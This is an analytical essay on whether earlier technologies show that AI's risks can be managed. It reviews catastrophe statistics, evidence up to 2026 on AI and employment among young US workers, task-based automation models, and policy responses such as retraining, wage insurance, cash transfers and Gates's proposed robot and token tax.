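Anyone can make the second premise look strong by listing cars, aircraft and ozone-depleting chemicals, or weak by listing lead, asbestos and opioids. The examples people remember aren't a fair sample. People who live with a solved problem take the solution for granted and may remember the technology as harmless. But people have little to remember about a danger averted early, and news reports favour disasters. These biases work in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

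Better memory would not fix the bias in our record of the worst outcomes, because nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Suppose the people on each of 1,000 planets face a 50% risk of extinction over a century, and those on each of another 1,000 face a 1% risk. At the end of the century, every planet in either group that still has historians will have a record without an extinction.

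The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this doesn't make the record worthless, because survival is still evidence that the risk was low. In the example, about 990 planets survive in the safer group and 500 in the other, so a survivor who knows nothing else should consider the safer group about twice as likely. Thomas seems to be right, but two to one is weak evidence. The selection effect also matters less for disasters that leave many survivors, as most imagined nuclear wars would.

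### Counting catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted catastrophes systematically, which avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. He wrote a program to collect events from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% in under ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

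Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, or about 2% a year. Events are rarer roughly in proportion to how deadly they are, so an event that kills 10% of humanity has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over 25 years. The older records are probably incomplete, since the count jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s even for famines, which better farming should have made less common.

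Two of Steinhardt's results support the precedent argument. First, although people have invented many technologies, none directly caused any of the 17 worst events, and the technological disasters he examined killed far fewer people. Second, his larger list has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second half. Better food production and storage plausibly explain the drop in famines, so technology may have prevented more catastrophes than it caused.

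However, Steinhardt's threshold of one per cent of humanity is very high. It now amounts to more than 80 million people, and neither a century of American road deaths nor the deaths from leaded petrol come close to that. A technology can therefore stay off his list even if nobody managed it well. He also sorts events by their direct cause, so the list doesn't show how weapons and ships contributed to wars and conquests.

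Steinhardt himself estimates from his data a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points, which is a personal judgement. He lowers his estimate of AI's danger because past technologies caused no catastrophe, then raises it because AI resembles the causes of the worst events. He finds that huge natural events, organisms that copy themselves and adapt, and coordinated groups of people caused most of the human catastrophes and animal extinctions he examined. AI systems can copy themselves and learn quickly, and they could be trained to coordinate in large numbers. Few earlier technologies had any of those properties.

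### Gates's case against his own analogy

By December 2026, Gates was calling the comparison of AI with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" (*My open letter to Congress about AI*). His three main reasons that year were that AI can substitute for thought, that it affects many sectors at once, and that it will do so within about a decade.

In Bartha's terms, each reason matters only if it breaks the connection that made earlier transitions turn out well. The first reason does this for jobs. When machines took over farm work, people could move to offices because no machine could do office work. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, workers may not be able to recover this way again. The same difference seems less important for deepfakes, because a viewer can learn to check where a video came from whether or not the program that made it can think.

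The second reason is that AI may spread everywhere, which would leave displaced workers with fewer sectors that are still hiring. Gates adds that a labour ministry may understand the job market but not the security risks, while a competition regulator may miss the effects on children. He points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government went through its largest reorganisation since the Second World War to improve a single function, national security, and he thinks AI will demand much more.

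Of the reasons to doubt that past successes apply to AI, speed has the most support from the historical cases. The fastest success, the treaty on CFCs, came 13 years after the first warning. American seat belt rules and the ban on leaded petrol each took more than half a century. If AI changes most office work within ten years, a response at the usual pace will come after most of the harm. The ten-year timeline is Gates's forecast, though, and the argument from precedent is much stronger if the change is slower.

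Defenders of the argument reply that every transition looked unprecedented to the people living through it. In 1964 a group of American scientists, economists and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, warned President Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between jobs and income. US employment has more than doubled since then. Past false alarms justify asking for strong evidence before accepting a new warning. But the machines of 1964 could do very little of what office workers did, whereas Gates was judging programs that already wrote code better than he could. And the Industrial Revolution really was unprecedented. On Allen's figures, British workers waited about 60 years for wages to catch up.

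The other reply is that institutions are stronger now. Britain in 1800 had no factory inspectors, no unemployment insurance and few voters. A rich democracy today has inspectors, unemployment insurance and wide suffrage, as well as regulators for cars, drugs and aircraft. Governments can also move quickly in an emergency, as when regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. This reply is somewhat convincing for harms that look like an emergency, but less so for slow or scattered losses. The United States already had most of these institutions during the China shock, and they did little for the workers who lost their jobs. Many of these institutions also depend on someone noticing a harm, proving its cause and passing a rule, which takes decades.

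In his August essay, Gates rejects comparisons with past job transitions but proposes an international AI organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone agreements. He is now using history as a source of designs, for which a much weaker analogy is enough. Inspectors might be able to check data centres much as they check enrichment plants, even if the success of nuclear inspections is weak evidence that AI's risks can be managed.

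## Has AI cost people their jobs so far?

By late 2026, AI had not caused job losses large enough to stand out in US employment or unemployment figures. But American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best, and AI is probably part of the reason. AI's share of the decline is hard to estimate because interest rates rose sharply in the same year that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

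Most studies of the question sort occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is high for software developers and customer service staff and low for nursing aides and builders. High exposure doesn't always mean fewer jobs. If AI lets developers work twice as fast, a firm might employ half as many, or it might cut its prices, sell more software and hire more developers.

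### The gap among young workers

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for anything that affected a firm's whole workforce equally, such as a drop in sales. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady.

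The three Stanford economists revised the study in August 2026. The new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest.

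On the economists' new measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% 11 months later. The earlier 16% figure isn't comparable because it includes a firm-level adjustment that they no longer use for their main estimate. They explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

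They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. So even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would come to at most 10% × 57% × 21 points, or about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

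The gap arose mostly because employers hired less. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California that tentatively found more layoffs among exposed graduates.

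To see whether the kind of AI use matters, the economists used Anthropic's data on requests to Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over from those in which they mostly get help with their own work. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, each standard deviation (a measure of spread) of extra automation was associated with about 10 points less employment growth. For workers over 40, the difference was less than one point. Using Claude for help was not associated with such a decline. Employers cutting back because of interest rates would have had no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

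Government records that link US workers to their employers also show a fall in hiring. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used these records to compare industries in each state. In the fifth of state industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Industry measures exposure less precisely than occupation does, since a bank employs both analysts and cleaners. Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately, when few employers could yet have reorganised their work around a chatbot, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

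### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms cautious about expanding, and new entrants suffer first when hiring stops. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release. Remote work is another possible cause of weak entry-level hiring, because beginners are harder to train when they are not in the office.

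Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that were similar in other respects. The table shows their estimates of how employment among 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimates use firms with records going back to 2018.

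| What the estimate allows for | Relative change | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. But the gap kept widening for years after rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

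Allowing for education matters much more. It halves the estimate, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn from books, in which case education is part of how AI does the damage, and allowing for it removes some of AI's effect as well. This is hard to settle with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, which leaves few similar jobs to compare. But poorer schooling can't fully explain the result, because even in occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed.

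The pandemic makes the trend harder to interpret because it temporarily favoured office jobs. Relative to young workers in the least exposed occupations, those in the most exposed gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by about November 2022. The other 17 or so took them below their pre-pandemic position.

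Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems fair about whether AI caused the gap, but it is less convincing about whether the gap exists, because it appears in two separate sets of records.

### Why unemployment tells a different story

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, using the monthly household survey that produces the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers, back to 2022. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had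 no degree. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment.

The official rate generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Adding them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

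The result doesn't rule out an effect too small for the survey to detect. The comparison years are a larger problem, because the payroll gap opened during those years. If AI had already raised graduate unemployment in 2024, for example, the test would measure only the further rise in 2026. The sample also excludes graduates who went back to university because they couldn't find work.

Broader comparisons show similar results. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, published an analysis on 14 October 2026 that found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to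 AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. But an analysis of the whole workforce could easily miss job losses confined to people in their early twenties. Recent graduates had done worse, with unemployment rising 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026.

A large employment gap can open between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs without unemployment rising. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. Employers then stop filling ten of the exposed jobs, and the ten people who would have taken them find other work. Exposed jobs now employ 90 people and other jobs employ 110. Employment in exposed jobs is 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs, yet everyone has a job. The gap is this large because each person who switches both shrinks the first group and enlarges the second.

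The ADP figures roughly fit this pattern. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%, so switching probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Some of those who switched may also have ended up in worse jobs, though the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports only a slight rise over three years in the share of recent graduates whose jobs don't require a degree.

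Payroll records and household surveys also cover different people. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, and a young worker's move to a small company outside the sample looks like a job loss. Surveys represent the whole country but reach few young workers in any one occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison for 2022 to 2024 with a large Census Bureau survey, they found a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The margin of error for the survey estimate included zero.

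The survey and ADP nearly agree on professional services, information and finance, where the survey put the gap at 21 points and ADP put it at 23. Most of their disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where ADP had a gap of 7 points, while in the survey young people's employment grew 25 points more in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Part of this difference reflects a change in how the Census Bureau accounts for immigration. The rest could mean that hospitals, schools and public agencies took on some of the young office workers whom banks and software firms no longer hired.

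### People who were never hired

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, describes an attempt to count the US white-collar jobs that were never created. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US projected the growth in these jobs between 2005 and 2019 forward to the present. If that growth had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing 1.5 million workers. Entry-level postings were 3% to 8% below their recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed across the economy as a whole.

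The estimate of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is uncertain because it compares employment with a projection. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if growth had continued at its old pace. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the shortfall.

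Surveying workers is more direct, but it misses almost all of this group, because people can't report losing a job they never had. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. Dixon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

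Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people, so a few careless answers would change the result noticeably. Everyone in the sample also had a job at the time, so the survey missed people who had lost work to AI and were still looking. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers some of that group. In summer 2025, 13% of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year thought AI had played a role, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

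A poll's wording can make job losses look much more common. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. This is compatible with Dixon's 3%. If each person has a 3% chance of having lost a job to AI, the chance of at least one loss in a group of ten is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and most people know the work history of more than ten others. Neither workers nor their employers always know the real reason for a layoff, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

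### Denmark and Britain

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish government records of jobs and pay to surveys from 2023 and 2024 of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that hadn't. According to SIEPR's summary, AI had changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. The estimates ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than about 2%.

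This is stronger evidence than a survey too small to detect much, because it puts an upper limit on the size of the effect. But that limit applies to early chatbots, which could not carry out a long task alone. An average across all ages could also hide losses among beginners. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen since 2022, much as it had in the United States.

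### The national totals

US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November because people left the workforce, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. In a workforce of about 170 million, 178,000 unemployed people giving up their job search would be enough to lower the rate from 4.1% to 4.0%, even if no one found work.

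The national unemployment rate alone can't show whether AI has cost people their jobs, because it combines any jobs AI eliminates with the jobs it adds and the effects of the wider economy. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) says high interest rates and inflation have slowed hiring. AI also adds jobs while companies build the equipment for it. Manufacturers took on 13,000 people in November, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI.

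AI might also lower employees' share of national income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners as profits, rent or interest. In the United States this share has tended to fall since about 2000, so the decline began some two decades before ChatGPT.

The share of income that goes to employees can fall without anyone losing a job. If employees receive half of all income, and their pay then rises by 3% while total income rises by 4%, their share drops to 49.5%. AI could lower the share by replacing workers or by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Weak bargaining power or higher profits in unrelated industries would also lower it, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The share is still worth watching, because workers can fall behind even while the number of jobs grows, as happened in Britain's early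 factories.

### What the record says about manageability

The harm so far has been modest for the workforce as a whole. The payroll gap and the missing white-collar jobs each amount to roughly 1% of employment, even if AI caused all of both, and the two probably overlap. The harm may still be serious for someone leaving university in 2026 who wants to be a programmer, because people who miss out on a first job also miss the experience that leads to a second.

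Small job losses so far are weak evidence that people could manage large ones. Losses could be small because displaced workers recovered quickly or because employers displaced few of them, and the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. SIEPR reports that only about 20% of US firms used AI by the Census Bureau's count, usually for one or two functions. Only 5% of firms had noticed any effect on their employment, and gains were as common as losses. Governments have hardly had to respond yet, so their ability to do so remains mostly untested.

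Economists have better data on jobs than they had for many earlier technologies. They can follow millions of workers with a delay of a month or two, and the Stanford group updates its main figures every month. But four years after ChatGPT's release, they still can't say how much of the gap AI caused. A government that waited for agreement on the cause would not have acted yet, and help designed for laid-off workers would miss many of those affected.

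The evidence so far is also a weak guide to the effects of more capable systems. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, and the ADP study ended in June 2026, when many firms were still experimenting. Dixon warns that agents may automate more of a job and make some of today's AI skills less valuable. If agents start to replace experienced staff, the payroll data should eventually show a gap among people in their thirties and forties like the one among 22- to 25-year-olds. There was no such gap by June 2026, but employment in highly exposed occupations was growing slowly. Richardson estimates in *Canaries Dashboard* that it grew 0.1% over the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed occupations.

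## Could workers and governments cope with much larger job losses?

A rich country could probably afford to support its workers through far larger job losses than AI has caused so far. It is much less certain that its government would act in time, or that displaced workers would find jobs as good as the ones they lost.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction of mass job loss in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, but his prediction runs until 2030.

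### How automation removes work and creates it

Most economists who study automation use some version of the task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*. It divides production into many tasks, and employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Better machines then affect workers in three ways:

1. Displacement: machines take over some tasks, so a smaller share of income goes to workers.
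2. The productivity effect: costs fall, people buy more, and employers need more workers for the tasks that machines still can't do.
3. Reinstatement: new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as programming after the invention of the computer.

Workers' total pay is their share of income multiplied by total income. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 54%, total income has to grow by 11% to keep total pay the same. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person lowers the share without adding much income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", and supermarket self-checkouts are a common example.

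A mediocre AI system can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. Economist Benjamin Jones's *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) also argues that automation could be good for workers, because it lowers prices and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but only if the machines are vastly better than the people they replace. Jones wrote it after the payments company Block said AI tools would let it cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000.

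Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only about 0.35%, so new tasks were failing to make up for the losses long before ChatGPT.

### When lower prices create jobs

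Automation can add jobs in the industry that adopts it if lower prices increase sales enough. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit of a product by 40% and the price by 30%. With a constant elasticity ε, sales change by a factor of 0.7^(−ε) and employment by a factor of 0.6 × 0.7^(−ε).

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
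| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +20% | −28% |
| 1 | +43% | −14% |
| 1.43 | +67% | None |
| 2 | +104% | +22% |

Employment falls even at an elasticity of 1 because the price has fallen by a smaller percentage than the labour in each unit. The firm might be spending some of the saving on computing or keeping some of it as profit.

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) used two centuries of data on US textiles, steel and cars, and found that automation at first increased employment in these industries and later reduced it. When cloth was expensive, each price cut brought in many new buyers, but once most people had enough clothes, further cuts increased sales only slightly. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* concludes that industries with a lot of unmet demand are likely to add jobs as they automate. Software may be one of them. Tax preparation probably isn't, since a household needs only one return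 a year at any price.

This mechanism also works only if people keep doing a substantial part of the work. If AI removed 99% of the labour needed for each unit and the price fell by 70%, sales would have to grow a hundredfold to save the jobs, which would require a price elasticity of demand of about 3.8.

### Will there be enough new work?

David Autor and three colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. But a new task adds little to the demand for people if an AI system can learn it within months, and we can't infer from history how long people will be able to do new tasks before AI can.

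Some customers will pay for a person to serve them even when a machine is available. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that spending will shift to a "relational sector", in which the human provider is part of what the customer buys. Imas argues that the forces that once moved 40% of American workers off farms will move people into this sector. That is plausible for child care and live music, but few people care who processes their insurance claim. The sector also needs customers with money. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how output could shrink if most people couldn't afford what machines produce and the machines' owners already had all they wanted.

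Slow adoption may give people more time to adjust. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the tasks that machines do badly as weak links, which limit the gains from automating everything else. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these weak links delay explosive growth by decades. However, people can lose their jobs before explosive growth begins. A call centre, for example, can replace its staff while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

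Displaced workers also need other sectors to be hiring. According to Pringle, Gates expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal jobs to go first. He also expects robots on construction sites by the end of the decade, so a paralegal who retrained as a builder could then have to compete with them for work.

### What if machines could do everything?

People might still have jobs even if machines were better at every task, because it is efficient to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people. *What will remain for people to do* lists this principle, comparative advantage, as one of three limits to automation, along with customers' preference for people and moral objections to giving some tasks to machines. But comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage. If $2 of computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work equally well, no employer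 has a financial reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because the supply of people is limited. For example, if people's work is worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1%, even if nobody's pay has fallen.

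Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn more. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy could outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

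Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is only that total wages won't fall below their level in an economy with no computing power. Wages could still rise far above that level and then fall most of the way back. The guarantee also doesn't cover individual trades. In Restrepo's model, workers in a trade take a pay cut when AI suddenly becomes able to do the last task that only they could do. Pay adjusts gradually if computing power is the main constraint, but it can drop abruptly if the constraint is better algorithms.

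Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They find that wages collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it. Wages can fall even earlier if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, because there are then too many workers for the remaining tasks. If automation is slow enough, or the complexity of human tasks has no limit, wages may rise forever.

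These results depend heavily on whether machines take over the last few tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps most of Restrepo's framework but assumes that physical work takes far more computing power to automate than office work. If automating physical work stays too expensive, people keep doing it and labour keeps a positive share of income. Jones and Tonetti find that labour's share eventually falls to zero with full automation, but that capital's share falls to zero if some essential tasks always need people. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income survives the approach to full automation only if AI raises the value of the remaining human work faster than that work disappears.

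Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a more encouraging result for economies still far from full automation. They estimate that further automation would raise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, although labour's share of income would fall. This assumes competitive markets, and it holds only while labour's share is above the level that maximises wages. Below that level, further automation lowers wages.

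### A fast transition by 2030

People working now have more reason to care about the next few years than about the long-run limit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models three paths for the US economy up to the start of 2030. It doesn't assign them probabilities. "Cognitive" jobs here are management, professional, sales and office jobs.

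| Outcome in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks that AI has affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
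| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario. Much of the unemployment arises because people find it hard to change occupation. In the data behind the model, only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find work take a job outside the cognitive occupations.

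In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because their share of the economy is one quarter smaller but the economy is one third larger. Total pay in cognitive jobs is 31% lower, though, and total pay in other jobs is higher by nearly the same amount, so a government that tracked only the overall total would miss the loss in cognitive jobs.

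The large pay rise for builders, carers and electricians depends on the model's assumption that robots will not progress rapidly before 2030. The average wage also depends on how quickly investors supply new capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI under the main assumption about capital, but 9.2% lower if the supply of capital responds weakly.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario. That is roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people. A tax of about 16% on all capital income would raise that amount, and owners of capital would still have about 50% more than without AI, provided that the tax did not discourage investment. But if AI turned out to be a so-so technology, compensating workers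 could use up most of the gains.

### Do retraining, wage insurance and cash payments work?

Retraining has a mixed record. In a national experiment in the 2010s, researchers working for the US Labor Department randomly assigned job seekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of help. Offering people money for training did not raise their earnings over 30 months. But many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, which made a benefit harder to detect.

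Programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for jobs in a particular industry do better. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed randomised trials in 2022 and found that these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%. Most participants were low-paid workers trying to move up, so the results may not apply to a laid-off lawyer. Some participants trained for IT support, which AI may now automate.

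The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for Americans who lose their jobs to imports. He compared similar workers whose applications had gone to more and less lenient officials. Those who got help, including retraining, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who didn't, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more each year.

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference if they take a new job at lower pay. The US trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over, replacing half the loss up to a total of $10,000 over two years. In a 2024 study, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The scheme appears to have paid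 for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. An earlier randomised trial in Canada found much smaller effects on employment, so the US result may partly reflect how the US scheme worked or whom it served.

Retraining and wage insurance work only if there are vacancies to fill. In a normal year, a few thousand displaced workers can train for jobs that already exist. If a fifth of cognitive workers were looking for work at the same time, many would be competing for the same jobs, and the trials provide little evidence about what would happen then.

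Cash payments can support people even when there are few job vacancies. In a trial partly funded by Sam Altman, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In the 2024 results, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the workforce by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, so they kept most of the extra money. The payments did not lead them to better-paid work.

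The pandemic provides better evidence about large job losses. In March 2020, about two weeks after the declaration of a national emergency, Congress passed a law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent cheques to most households. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April, yet the poverty rate, counting government help, fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020. This shows that a government can replace lost income quickly when the cause is obvious and most voters feel the danger. Congress also expected the emergency to end, and it borrowed the money.

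### Gates's proposals and the replies

Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately. Gates argues that this encourages companies to replace people. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that a tax would "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He would exempt purely beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education.

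Oren Etzioni told ABC News that a tax on robots that replace workers makes sense, but that taxing tokens is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter". Tokens measure how much work an AI system does, which can be a poor guide to how many people it replaces. A hospital might use millions of tokens to check prescriptions without dismissing anyone, while a call centre might replace a hundred people with a small, cheap model. Etzioni also warned that Americans might switch to Chinese models to avoid the tax. A government could tax purchases from foreign suppliers too, but it would struggle to count the tokens used by a model that a company downloads and runs on its own computers.

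Economists objected when Gates first proposed a robot tax in 2017. Former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University argued that it would reduce investment and growth, and could lower hiring and wages where robots help people do their jobs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, also disagrees with the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). Gates answers that critics neglect the value of work itself, and that a country made rich by AI can afford some inefficiency to keep people employed. This is a reasonable defence of a modest tax, but a tax that only slows replacement "a little" would protect few jobs, so its main benefit would be the revenue.

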